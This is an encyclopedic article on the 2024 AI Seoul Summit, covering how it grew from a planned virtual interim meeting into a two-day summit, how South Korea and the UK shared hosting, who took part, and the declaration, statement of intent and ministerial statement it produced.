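# The 2024 AI Seoul Summit: Korea–UK co-hosting and the scaled-down format

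## The Bletchley summit and the plan for an interim meeting

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on the safety and governance of artificial intelligence (AI), on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was the second in a series that began at Bletchley Park, in England, in November 2023 and continued in Paris in February 2025. Heads of state and government held the leaders' session online on the first day. Technology ministers held the ministers' session in person in Seoul on the second day, while the Korean government ran a side event, the AI Global Forum, at the same site.

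The organizers first announced a "mini virtual summit", to be held roughly halfway between Bletchley and a further in-person summit in France. They intended it as an interim meeting to review progress since Bletchley and prepare for the next full summit. Over the following six months the plan grew, and the Seoul event became partly an interim meeting and partly a summit in its own right. The organizers wanted an interim meeting because of what governments had agreed at Bletchley and how much they had left open.

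### What governments agreed at Bletchley

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Ministers, company executives, academics and civil society groups attended to discuss frontier AI. *Global powers sign Bletchley declaration on AI safety*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the British government's definition of the term, which in substance is general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. Because this definition compares models with their rivals and sets no fixed score or size, the models it covers change with each major release.

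On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), that day's press release, lists Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, the United States and China among them. China's endorsement mattered to the host. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, recalled that some people had told him not to invite China and others had said he would never reach an agreement with it.

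The signatories recognized that frontier AI could be dangerous because people might misuse it deliberately or because its makers might lose control of systems that do not act as humans intend. They were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and they saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Their commitments were modest. They agreed to identify risks of shared concern, build up the scientific evidence on them, support a network of researchers, and develop their own domestic policies to suit their circumstances and laws, but they set no common rules.

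The second day produced a more practical agreement among fewer governments. Ten countries and the leading AI companies signed a paper on safety testing, according to *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, by the law firm Bird & Bird. The countries would develop their own capacity to evaluate models, "depending on their circumstances", and the companies would support independent testing of the next version of their models. Sunak said in his speech that until then, only the companies that built the models had tested them for safety.

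A government needs skilled staff to do such testing. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain launched one at Bletchley, describing it as the world's first, and the United States announced its own at the same summit.

Governments also backed a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, agreed to lead the writing, with advisers from the participating countries. Sunak took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the body that assesses climate research for governments.

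The summit left many questions open. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants disagreed over whether to prioritise extreme risks from frontier AI or the harms that AI was already doing to elections, equality and human rights. It also lists eight "more ambitious policies" for future sessions. Several participants thought that the companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Some suggested that governments might in certain circumstances presume a model dangerous until it was proved safe, and require it to pass through "gates" before release. Governments might also test models early in training as well as before and after release, limit how often a system may fail or surprise its users, and require an infallible off-switch for any AI in critical infrastructure. The remaining items were open-source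 models, interference in elections, and how to spread the benefits of AI widely.

The officials wrote that participants had agreed to return to these issues at the coming summits "by the Republic of Korea and France". They did not distinguish between the two meetings in that passage. On this reading, Korea would host a negotiation on hard questions, not just a progress check.

### Why every six months

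British officials argued for meeting again soon because frontier AI was advancing, so an agreement about it could not stay useful for long on its own. Participants at Bletchley expected considerably more powerful models in 2024 and saw a "narrow window" in which to act. Ministers repeated the argument to both Houses a week later in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They put the coming Korean and French meetings under the heading "Keeping up momentum" and said the work "cannot be rooted in a single moment".

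The Bletchley summit had started several pieces of work that had not yet produced results. The testing plan concerned models that companies had not released, the British institute was days old, and Bengio had been named chair of a report that was not yet written. The UK government said on 2 November that the report's findings would support future summits. A spring meeting also gave the report's writers, the institutes and the companies a deadline for having something to present.

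The evidence that anyone agreed to hold a summit every six months as a standing rule is thinner than later accounts suggest. Reuters reported in April 2024, in a story that Daily Sabah ran as *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024), that as Bletchley closed Sunak had promised events every six months so that governments could monitor the technology. The published text of his closing speech mentions no such interval. In the speech, he said that keeping AI safe was "not the work of a single summit", that it required an ongoing international process, and that Korea and France had both agreed to host further summits "next year". *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, credits the decision to the participants as a whole. Sunak may well have made the promise to reporters, but the British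 government announced only two dates that week, one six months away and one a year away, and named no host for anything after France.

### The first descriptions of the Korean meeting

According to the British press release of 1 November, Korea and Britain would hold a "mini virtual summit" within six months, and France would host the next in-person summit a year after Bletchley. The French presidency and the Korean spokesperson used the same terms in their statements for the release, with France looking forward to hosting the next in-person summit and Korea to co-hosting the mini virtual one. The Independent reported that South Korea would hold a "virtual mini-conference" and France a "full summit".

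Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, announced the two meetings in her opening remarks, but Reuters reported them as equals. The version published in The Korea Times, *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits* (2023), has South Korea hosting "the next global AI Safety Summit" and France the third gathering, and omits the words "mini" and "virtual".

The fullest description came from Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communication technology), which is in charge of the country's AI policy. In its announcement of 8 November, MSIT (2023) said the next meeting would take place by teleconference in six months. The organizers intended it as "an interim review for the follow-up measures to the first summit", and participants would discuss agenda items for "the second summit". The second summit must be the French one, since the Korean meeting could hardly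 prepare its own agenda. The ministry therefore counted Bletchley as the first summit and the French meeting as the second, and did not number the Korean meeting between them.

An interim meeting can therefore be defined as a smaller meeting between two full summits that checks whether governments and companies have done what they undertook to do and settles what the next summit should discuss. It can be held online because neither task requires leaders to travel. It needs to produce an honest account of progress and a draft agenda, but it does not have to adopt anything new.

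In the same announcement, however, the ministry promised in its subheading that Korea would become "a global leader in normative discussions on AI", and it said that Korea, as host, was already exploring additional agenda items. Lee Jong-ho, the minister, spoke of a heavy responsibility to gather the leading figures of the global AI debate "in one place", although the meeting was planned as a teleconference. He also wanted to take up new topics, including a framework for safety testing and the founding of AI safety research institutes. A government that hoped to shape international norms had little to gain from an online stocktake, so from the first week there was some pressure to expand the interim meeting.

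### How the plan changed

On 12 April 2024 the two hosts published the programme. The UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024) called the event the "AI Seoul Summit", without the words "mini", "virtual" or "safety". The meeting would now last two days. Sunak and the Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, would chair the leaders' session online on 21 May. This session was the virtual summit originally planned. The hosts had added a second day, when digital ministers would meet separately in Seoul.

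The agenda had also widened. The Bletchley summit had focused on safety, with some time for AI's potential benefits. The hosts now made innovation and inclusion, meaning a fair spread of AI's benefits, separate subjects alongside safety. They called the leaders' session "Building upon the AI Safety Summit: towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future". Lee said he hoped the summit would strengthen cooperation "on not only AI safety but also AI innovation and inclusion".

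The hosts did not say in their announcement why they had added the in-person day. Lee's November remarks suggest that one motive was to give Korea a more visible role than it would have had in a video call. The hosts also had more subjects to cover. With the added day, each government had to decide whether to send a minister to Seoul for a meeting first planned as a teleconference.

The Seoul summit also opened about three weeks late, as the "next 6 months" announced on 1 November had ended on 1 May 2024. This was a minor delay for a diplomatic meeting, but the French summit slipped further. The hosts' April programme placed it "over the next 12 months", which allowed a date as late as the following spring. Digital Watch's *AI Safety Summit 2024* (2024) still had France hosting six months after Seoul, which would have meant November. Reuters reported on 29 April that the French government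 had postponed its summit to 2025. GZERO Media's *Bletchley leaders gather in Seoul* reported that the date was still open when the delegates met in May. France settled on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* page.

Reuters gave no reason for the postponement, but a late start may help explain it. According to AFNU (2025), the French association for the United Nations, President Emmanuel Macron put Anne Bouverot, an engineer and company executive, in charge of organizing the summit only in March 2024. A November date would have left her about eight months, and the five groups that prepared the summit's themes did not start work until the summer. Paris was also about to host the Olympic Games, which may also have contributed. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, Bouverot remarked that the summit would come six months after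 the Games, but she did not say that they had caused the delay. The late start looks like the better explanation, though this is an inference from the order of events rather than from any French statement of the reason.

The postponement left Seoul as the only summit in the series in 2024, instead of the two Sunak had announced. The gap between Bletchley and the next full summit grew from twelve months to fifteen, and the gap between Seoul and that summit grew from about six months to nearly nine. Governments that wanted to announce something together within the series that year would have to do so in Seoul.

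### How far Seoul was an interim meeting

The "mini" summit in Seoul lasted two days, as long as the one at Bletchley. However, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, from GovAI, a centre for the study of AI governance, describes Seoul as "a one-day event involving about 30 governments". That count may leave out the day of the leaders' session, which was held online.

The virtual format for leaders stayed closer to the plan, and it is the feature that best fits the word "interim". Leaders did not travel, which was the main saving in the original idea, and ministers held the in-person part. The difference from Bletchley was one of degree, because Yoon had joined the leaders there by video, according to MSIT. But the host and several other leaders did meet in person at Bletchley, while no part of the Seoul programme brought heads of government together in one place.

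The guest list fits the plan for an interim meeting worst. A small review meeting could have had a short list, such as the ten countries that had signed the paper on testing and the companies concerned. CSIS found that the hosts of Seoul followed the same invitation list as Bletchley, even in inviting China only to the ministers' meeting. Reuters wrote in April that the event had always been called a "mini summit", but also that its organizers had advertised something comparable to Bletchley. If fewer people came, it was because invitees declined, not because the hosts had planned a smaller list.

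The review that MSIT had described remained in the programme. The hosts asked a select group of company leaders to report in the leaders' session on how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments, and CSIS confirms that industry representatives presented the safety measures they had taken. Bengio's report was also at an interim stage, and the version released for Seoul was the first of two parts. Commentators continued to treat Seoul as a step towards the next summit. *Key Outcomes of the AI Seoul Summit* (Buckley, 2024), written for the British trade association techUK, referred to the months ahead "on the road to the France Summit", and GZERO Media expected Seoul to serve as an interim meeting before a longer one in France.

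The wider agenda, however, suggests that Seoul was more than an interim meeting. A meeting held to review earlier promises takes its agenda from them, but Yoon told the leaders that Seoul would "expand the scope of discussion to innovation and inclusivity". CSIS reports the complaint that the new subjects diluted what had set Bletchley apart from many other diplomatic meetings on AI, and grants that it "has some merit". Equity was already on the list of unfinished business from Bletchley, though, and one of that summit's five official objectives had been to show how safe AI could do good around the world. In November the British chair had treated inclusion as one theme among several, whereas the hosts of Seoul gave it and innovation the same rank as safety. This was a choice about the direction of the whole series, which one would expect a full summit to make.

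The texts issued at Seoul are the clearest evidence that the summit became more than the interim meeting it was planned as. From the start, the hosts aimed for more than a chair's summary, which the chair writes in its own name and nobody has to negotiate. In a French-language briefing before the meeting, the Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, predicted a leaders' declaration, a ministers' statement and an annex on the science of AI safety. All three were issued. Ten countries and the European Union backed cooperation on AI safety in the annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). CSIS describes this as an agreement that their safety institutes would work as a network. Separately, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to publish safety frameworks,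 which is among the featured announcements on the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page. By comparison, Bletchley had produced one declaration by all the governments present and one paper on testing by some of them.

Governments had to negotiate the wording of three texts at Seoul, and the companies took on an obligation that they had not had before. Some of the documents continued work from November, however, so counting them can mislead. The leaders' annex referred to the Bletchley statement on testing, and a network of institutes is a natural next step once several countries have or plan their own. A strict interim meeting might have recorded that step as progress. At the close of the ministers' session, Donelan called the Seoul agreements "the beginning of Phase Two of our AI Safety agenda" in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, rather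 than presenting the result as a review.

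## How South Korea and the United Kingdom shared the hosting

Governments that co-host a summit share the chair, the agenda and the negotiation of its texts. In Seoul, Korea and Britain paired their chairs by rank. According to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*, Yoon and Sunak would co-chair the leaders' session, and Lee Jong-ho and Michelle Donelan would co-host the ministers' session the next day. Korea did more of the on-site work, however, and the two governments wanted different things from the summit.

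### Who did what

Korea began acting as co-host six months before the Seoul summit. Its delegation gave opening and closing statements at the Bletchley ministers' meeting because Korea would co-host the next summit, and MSIT reported that many countries then asked the Koreans for meetings. MSIT led the preparations and planned to work with the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The president's office was also involved in the preparations, and two of its officials briefed the press on the eve of the summit: Wang Yun-jong, a deputy national security adviser, and Park Sang-wook, the president's senior secretary for science and technology.

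On the British side, Donelan headed the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Henry de Zoete advised Sunak on AI. De Zoete had led the government's work on the Bletchley summit and on its AI safety institute. He was Britain's co-lead sherpa for Seoul. A sherpa negotiates a summit's texts on a leader's behalf.

Ministers met at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in Seoul, where Lee and Donelan held a joint press briefing at the end, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors*. Korea ran the AI Global Forum there on the same day. Wang traced the forum to proposals for international AI and digital norms that Yoon made in 2023 at the UN General Assembly and at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, according to Daum's *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week*. In his *Opening Remarks* (2024) to the forum, Foreign Minister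 Cho Tae-yul distinguished it from the summit, thanking Donelan and her delegation as co-hosts of the parallel event.

On 20 May, the same week as the summit, Britain separately issued a joint statement with Canada on cooperation between their AI safety institutes, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*.

### What each government wanted

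Britain wanted Seoul to continue Bletchley's safety work. In a message for the leaders' session, Sunak called managing the risks of AI "one of the most profound responsibilities" leaders faced, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Managing AI risks is 'profound responsibility', Sunak will tell world leaders*. His government also had unfinished projects that required other countries' participation. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, describes the AI safety institute and the scientific report that Bengio chaired as major British contributions. In May 2024 only an interim version of the report existed, and most countries had no institute. The agreement at Seoul to link the institutes in a network therefore gave Britain much of what it wanted.

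Korea wanted to help write the rules for AI, and wanted them to cover more than safety. Yoon had been calling for international digital norms since a visit to New York in September 2022. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) listed his speeches on the subject at the UN, New York University and the Sorbonne. He also cited the Digital Bill of Rights, which Korea had announced in September 2023 with five principles: freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. Safety and innovation became two of the three headings at Seoul, and the third, inclusivity, is close to fairness and solidarity. Yoon presented the summit as one more step towards global rules, after Bletchley, the first UN resolution on AI and the G7's guidelines for developers.

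Yoon put safety first among his three goals, welcomed the British and American safety institutes, and promised a Korean one that would serve as a "node" in a global network. On innovation, he called for free and open research, and on inclusivity, he said people should benefit from AI regardless of where they lived or how much they earned.

At the presidential office's briefing on 20 May, officials spoke more openly about national standing. Daum reported that Park said leadership on digital norms would help Korea become an "AI G3" country, one of the top three in the world. Wang saw Korea's role as host as proof that other countries had recognized Yoon's initiatives and the strength of Korean companies. *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (Nam, 2024) described the summit as a place where countries would compete to lead the discussion of international rules.

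Korean officials' later claims show the same interest in standing. The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* reports the presidential office's view that Seoul had produced the first agreement among heads of state in the series. This was overstated, because a smaller group of leaders had already agreed to the paper on safety testing at Bletchley. Yoon was more accurate in his closing remarks, when he said that the Bletchley Declaration had been a ministerial agreement and that leaders had now adopted their own declaration.

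Korea wanted to help shape the rules for AI, but it favoured light regulation. At Bletchley, its delegation had told other governments that regulation should be minimal so as not to hold back the industry. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada noted that Korea's own draft AI law had failed to pass before the summit, which made it harder for the government to present its own practice as a model. Principles on safety, innovation and inclusivity suited the government because it could help write them without first settling the debate at home.

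### The joint article

On 20 May, Yoon and Sunak set out a common position in an article for Britain's i newspaper and Korea's JoongAng Ilbo. The Japan Times (2024) gives its title as "Only global AI standards can stop a race to the bottom". The two leaders wrote that efforts to govern AI had been positive but had left "significant gaps", and that the summit would help create a vision for closing them.

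They offered three principles, summarized in The Asia Business Daily's *Joint Op-Ed Ahead of AI Seoul Summit*. On innovation, they wanted governments to invest in computing infrastructure and research and to avoid overregulating startups. On safety, they recalled that governments had promised at Bletchley to assess AI's risks, and said companies should now assess and respond to them too. On inclusivity, they promised to work with partners so that AI would help with problems such as poverty and climate change.

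The safety passage is the most specific of the three. In it, the leaders said they would press companies at the summit to show how they assessed and handled risk "within their organizations". Sixteen companies made a pledge on this the next day. In the passages on innovation and inclusivity, the leaders described good policy in general and made no requests. Britain thus kept the most concrete item, and Korea gained a broader agenda. The order of the principles is weak evidence of which host had more influence, since innovation came first in the article but safety came first in both the British programme and Yoon's speech.

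The hosts called for global standards but also warned against regulation. They avoided most of the conflict between these positions by asking for safeguards from the developers of the most advanced models and for restraint in regulating startups. This approach works only while few startups build frontier models, and the leaders' article included no rule for a small company that built one.

### The case for and against joint hosting

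*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the fullest analysis of the arrangement. It uses Seoul as its example of joint hosting, which it compares with three other ways to choose hosts: a fixed rotation among countries, a vote between competing bids, and rotation among regions.

The memo predates the Paris summit, so it could not compare Seoul with what followed. De Zoete, one of its four primary authors, had negotiated for one of the hosts. He knew the process from the inside, but he also had reason to think well of the result. None of the 30 authors lists a Korean affiliation, although organizers of the earlier summits took part in a workshop that informed the memo.

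Velasco and colleagues argue that joint hosting spreads the cost, builds continuity into the summit series, brings different perspectives together and lets the hosts learn from each other. They also say that two hosts have more to coordinate and may reach deadlock if they disagree on an important issue.

The memo contains no figures for Seoul, so the argument about cost is based on the programme. Holding the leaders' session online probably saved more than sharing the hosting did, because nobody had to provide travel, security and accommodation for heads of government. Korea still had to provide a site for the ministers and run its own forum. Britain mainly contributed work it had already done, including the guest list and contacts with companies, which would have spared Korea some effort but is not the same as sharing the expense.

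The argument from continuity has more evidence. De Zoete worked on both summits, the companies reported on promises they had made at the first, and the hosts invited the same governments. When reporters asked why China was not invited to the leaders' session, a presidential official answered that the hosts had mainly considered those who had attended at Bletchley, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. By reusing the previous guest list, the hosts avoided settling a difficult question again, but Korea also inherited the limits of Britain's choice.

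Having two perspectives did change the agenda. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada credits Korea, as co-host, with broadening the discussion to innovation and inclusivity. Korea was not solely responsible, since Bletchley had left the spread of AI's benefits to be addressed later and Sunak endorsed all three principles. Korea's influence is clearer on low-power AI chips, in which it had a national interest as a semiconductor producer. Its minister, Lee, had raised them at Bletchley as an answer to AI's energy use, and six months later the ministers in Seoul adopted a statement encouraging their use.

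Velasco and colleagues see no harm in such a broad agenda. They cite Seoul as a precedent for discussing the opportunities of advanced AI while keeping its governance at the centre, and they contrast this with the French plan, which included subjects such as the future of work. Still, the hosts combined their perspectives by adding subjects, so they did not have to decide whether safety or innovation should take priority if the two conflicted.

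The evidence on coordination is less favorable. On 8 May, less than two weeks before the summit, the European Commission asked the EU's member states to let it sign three texts. According to the Council of the EU's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024), the Commission told them that the organizers had revealed "only at a late stage" that they planned to have documents signed. The Commission therefore combined two steps of its procedure. National delegations saw drafts on 8 May and sent comments, revised versions followed on 13 May, and ministers were due to approve them on 21 May, the day of the leaders' session. On 20 May, Park told reporters that governments were still consulting on the wording of the leaders' declaration.

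Joint hosting could have contributed to this delay, because two hosts must agree on a draft before they can send it to anyone else, but the Commission did not blame the shared hosting. A single host working to the same timetable might have been just as late, because the series had no secretariat, the plan had grown from a video call into a two-day summit, and the EU needs the consent of 27 governments.

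The hosts avoided deadlock, and governments adopted all three texts. But this was an easy test, because the texts were not binding and each host could include its own priority without removing the other's. The hosts could also follow precedents from Bletchley, as they did over China. A dispute over a new issue on which only one host could get its way, such as a legal duty on companies, would have been a much harder test.

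Velasco and colleagues prefer a vote between bids and do not recommend joint hosting. The vote would take place two years ahead, and hosting would pass between regions where possible. For continuity they would rely on a "troika", in which the previous, current and next hosts work together. This would keep earlier hosts involved without requiring two governments to agree on every part of one summit.

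### The French and Indian chairs in Paris

The next summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, also had two chairs, Macron and Indian prime minister Narendra Modi. The French government organized it, so India is better described as a co-chair than a co-host.

Britain had hosted the previous summit when it co-hosted Seoul, whereas India, the co-chair in Paris, would host the next one, in New Delhi in February 2026. As a previous host, Britain passed on its contacts and reminded others of what they had promised. As a future host, India could learn how the summit works and begin to make the case for its own agenda. Modi used his speech in Paris to call for wider access to technology, especially in the Global South, the poorer countries mainly of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

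Neither pairing was a full troika, because Seoul's left out the next host and Paris's left out the previous one. The Paris pairing came closer to another of the memo's suggestions, that a Global North country and a Global South country could host together. Britain and Korea were both wealthy countries with their own AI industries, and both wanted a safety institute. They had fewer differences to resolve, which may help explain why they agreed so readily.

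### How soon the chairs lost office

Sunak called a general election on 22 May 2024, the day the ministers met in Seoul. The Labour Party won it on 4 July, and he left office the next day, about six weeks after co-chairing the leaders' session. Donelan lost her seat in the election, and de Zoete left his role as the prime minister's adviser that month. Lee Jong-ho also left his post that summer. Yoo Sang-im was science minister by 26 September, according to the South Korean presidential office's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024).

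Yoon stayed in office longer, but he declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly impeached him on 14 December, which suspended his powers. When the Paris summit opened, none of the four people who had chaired the Seoul sessions could speak for a government. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025.

Both countries lost their leaders before the next full summit, which weakens the argument that joint hosting builds in continuity because one host can carry on the work if the other changes course. In their article, Yoon and Sunak had promised to work together on AI "for the years to come", but they were in office together for less than two months after it was published.

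Britain's new Labour government declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, saying the text did not go far enough on global governance and national security. The refusal alone is weak evidence that Britain had dropped Sunak's concerns, though Opinio Juris describes a "sharp turn" in British policy.

Korean policy stayed fairly consistent despite the turnover in office-holders. Wang was still a deputy national security adviser in March 2025, when he chaired a meeting on the security threats from AI (South Korea's presidential office, *「National AI Security Consultative Group」 Launched*, 2025). The Presidential Committee on AI, a standing body that Yoon inaugurated in September 2024, had also taken up the aim of joining the top three AI countries. Yoon's successor, Lee Jae Myung, continued to seek an international role for Korea. In *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*,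 Lee (2026) presented the country's vision for AI to business leaders in California.

The companies' pledge depended least on who held office, since the signatories had until the French summit to publish their frameworks regardless of who governed in London or Seoul.

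## The online leaders' session and the ministers' meeting in Seoul

Yoon and Sunak chaired a video call of about an hour and a half with a small group of allied governments and a few senior figures from AI companies. The next afternoon, Lee and Donelan chaired a longer meeting in person in Seoul, with more governments, including China's.

### The leaders' session on 21 May

The UK government's official programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists a welcome reception given by Korea's foreign minister and the leaders' session for the first day. The organizers scheduled the session for 8:30 to 10 p.m. in Seoul, according to The Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*. It ended twelve minutes late, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*. When it began, it was 7:30 a.m. in Washington,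 12:30 p.m. in London and 1:30 p.m. in Paris, Berlin and Rome, so leaders on three continents could join at a reasonable hour, but it was 4:30 a.m. in California, where several of the invited companies have their headquarters.

Yoon presided from the state guest house at the Blue House, the former presidential compound in Seoul. A photograph published by MediaPen, a Korean news site, shows him there listening to the chairman of Samsung Electronics. Yoon was on the same video call as everyone else, although The Washington Times (2024) described him as attending in person and Sunak as joining remotely.

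Nam reported that the hosts had invited the leaders of the G7 (the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain), Singapore and Australia, along with the heads of the UN, the EU and the OECD. The invitations went out in both hosts' names. *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that Yoon and Sunak jointly invited Wong.

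According to The Asia Business Daily, the prime ministers of Canada, Italy, Japan and Singapore, the German chancellor and the French president joined the two chairs. Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States, and Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, represented the EU. António Guterres spoke for the UN and Mathias Cormann for the OECD. The newspaper also named eleven people from outside government. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral AI, Elon Musk of xAI, and the heads of Samsung Electronics and the Korean internet company Naver took part, as did senior executives from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, attended for his foundation.

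Accounts differ on whether Australia took part. The Italian government's *President Meloni's video message to the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists Australia's leader among the participants, as does *Global leaders vow to promote safe, inclusive AI at Seoul summit* (2024), a Korea Herald story carried by Daum. Japan's foreign ministry says Australia joined only in the outcome document. The Canadian Prime Minister's office leaves Australia out of its readout, and The Asia Business Daily named no Australian. The Japanese account is more likely because it deliberately singles out Australia, whereas the longer lists could have been compiled from the names on the declaration.

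### How much each leader could say

Without Australia, nine countries, the EU, two international organizations and eleven private figures took part. At least two of the private figures, the heads of Samsung and Naver, gave speeches. The session was scheduled for 90 minutes and lasted 102. If all 23 participants spoke, an equal share would have been a little under four minutes each as scheduled, or about four and a half in the actual time. The chairs took more than that. Yoon opened the session with remarks of about 500 words in English translation, and he also closed it.

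The published contributions fit this estimate. Giorgia Meloni's message is about 570 words in English, which would take roughly four minutes to deliver at an ordinary speaking pace. She warned that AI might replace intellectual work, concentrate wealth and hollow out the middle class, and then discussed Italy's plans for the G7.

Meloni and Fumio Kishida, the Japanese prime minister, sent video messages instead of joining the call. In the Japanese text of his message, *ＡＩソウル・サミット 首脳セッション 岸田総理発言（ビデオメッセージ）* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), Kishida said he regretted that he could not take part in real time. Because their messages were recorded, the two leaders could not answer the other speakers or agree to a change of wording.

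The Asia Business Daily wrote that the leaders and company heads brainstormed about how to limit AI's risks and share its benefits. The speeches were closer to prepared reports than to brainstorming. Justin Trudeau described a C$2.4 billion package for AI, including C$50 million for a safety institute. Kishida listed Japan's guidelines for business, its safety institute and its work on AI through the G7. Lee Jae-yong promoted the kind of efficient, low-power chips that his company, Samsung, makes.

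Lee Hae-jin, the founder of Naver, said he worried that if only a few AI models dominated the world, they would shape how future generations understood history and culture. He wanted many countries to have their own "sovereign AI". Other participants might well have disputed this, since several of the companies whose models he presumably had in mind were on the call, but neither Daum nor The Asia Business Daily reports that anyone replied.

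Officials negotiated the Seoul Declaration before the session, because the leaders could not have done so in the time available. Even without speeches, the leaders would have had ten minutes for each of its nine paragraphs and none for the annex. The EU's member states had been commenting on drafts since 8 May, and on the eve of the session Wang Yun-jong told reporters that the leaders would adopt an agreement and named its three probable headings. The UK government published the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) on the day of the session.

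This is normal for summits, where leaders usually approve what their sherpas have already settled. Regardless of its length, the leaders' session still mattered to the negotiation because it gave officials a deadline and put the names of heads of government on the result.

### The ministers' session on 22 May

The ministers met from 2:20 to 5:40 p.m. the next day at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST), Korea's first comprehensive government-funded research institute. The Asia Business Daily compared the site with Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War, because KIST had introduced supercomputers to Korea. The AI Global Forum ran the same day from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. Its high-level roundtable was in the morning, so ministers could attend it before their own meeting.

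Lee Jong-ho opened the session by saying that generative AI had developed faster in the previous six months than he and Donelan had expected when they met at Bletchley, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT*. The chairs had divided the afternoon into two parts.

The first part, "Action to strengthen AI safety", continued the work of the Bletchley summit most directly. Governments with safety institutes described their institutes' work and discussed how experts in different countries could work together. They also used the interim version of Bengio's report to discuss the risks of current and near-future frontier models, and planned the final version for the French summit.

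The programme for the second part, titled "Approach for sustainability and resilience", started from the idea that governments must prepare their societies for the harm AI might do, as well as make the models safer. Its examples were energy use and environmental damage, effects on jobs, mass-produced disinformation, and bias. Korea could also use this part to promote its low-power chips.

*Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, gives the Japanese delegation's account of the meeting. In the first part, Nishida introduced Japan's safety institute, then three months old, and said it would work with others on compatible ways to assess risk. The ministry lists 19 governments as the main participants, along with the European Commission, the UN and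 companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Samsung and the Chinese firm Tencent. Some governments did not send full ministers, including Japan, which sent Nishida, and Germany, which sent a state secretary.

The ministers met for more than twice as long as the leaders, but more people took part. The Asia Business Daily counted 21 delegations and 22 people from companies, universities and civil society. If all 43 had spoken for equal time, each would have had less than five minutes, so this meeting, like the leaders' session, left little time for drafting.

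### The three government texts

The two sessions produced three texts, none of them legally binding. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reprints all three in full.

The leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration, a general statement that safety, innovation and inclusivity are "interrelated goals" and that countries' different systems for governing AI should be able to work together. Its signatories are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union.

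The same ten countries and the EU signed the annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent. It describes how their safety institutes and similar bodies might cooperate, for example by sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building tests together. The signatories also declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners".

Twenty-seven countries and the EU issued the Seoul Ministerial Statement a day later. They named two kinds of severe risk, that a model might help someone make chemical or biological weapons and that it might evade human oversight. They planned to determine before the French summit at what point such risks become severe.

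The agreement on the Ministerial Statement depended little on the meeting itself. *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the UK government's official participants list, includes 19 of the statement's 27 countries: the ten that signed the leaders' texts, plus India, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. The other eight (Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria) are absent from both that list and the Japanese one, so they must have agreed to the text through diplomatic channels without sending a delegation.

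The statement also has sections on the leaders' three goals of safety, innovation and inclusivity, although ministers discussed safety in one part of the afternoon and sustainability and resilience in the other. Energy use, a main subject of the second discussion, appears under innovation.

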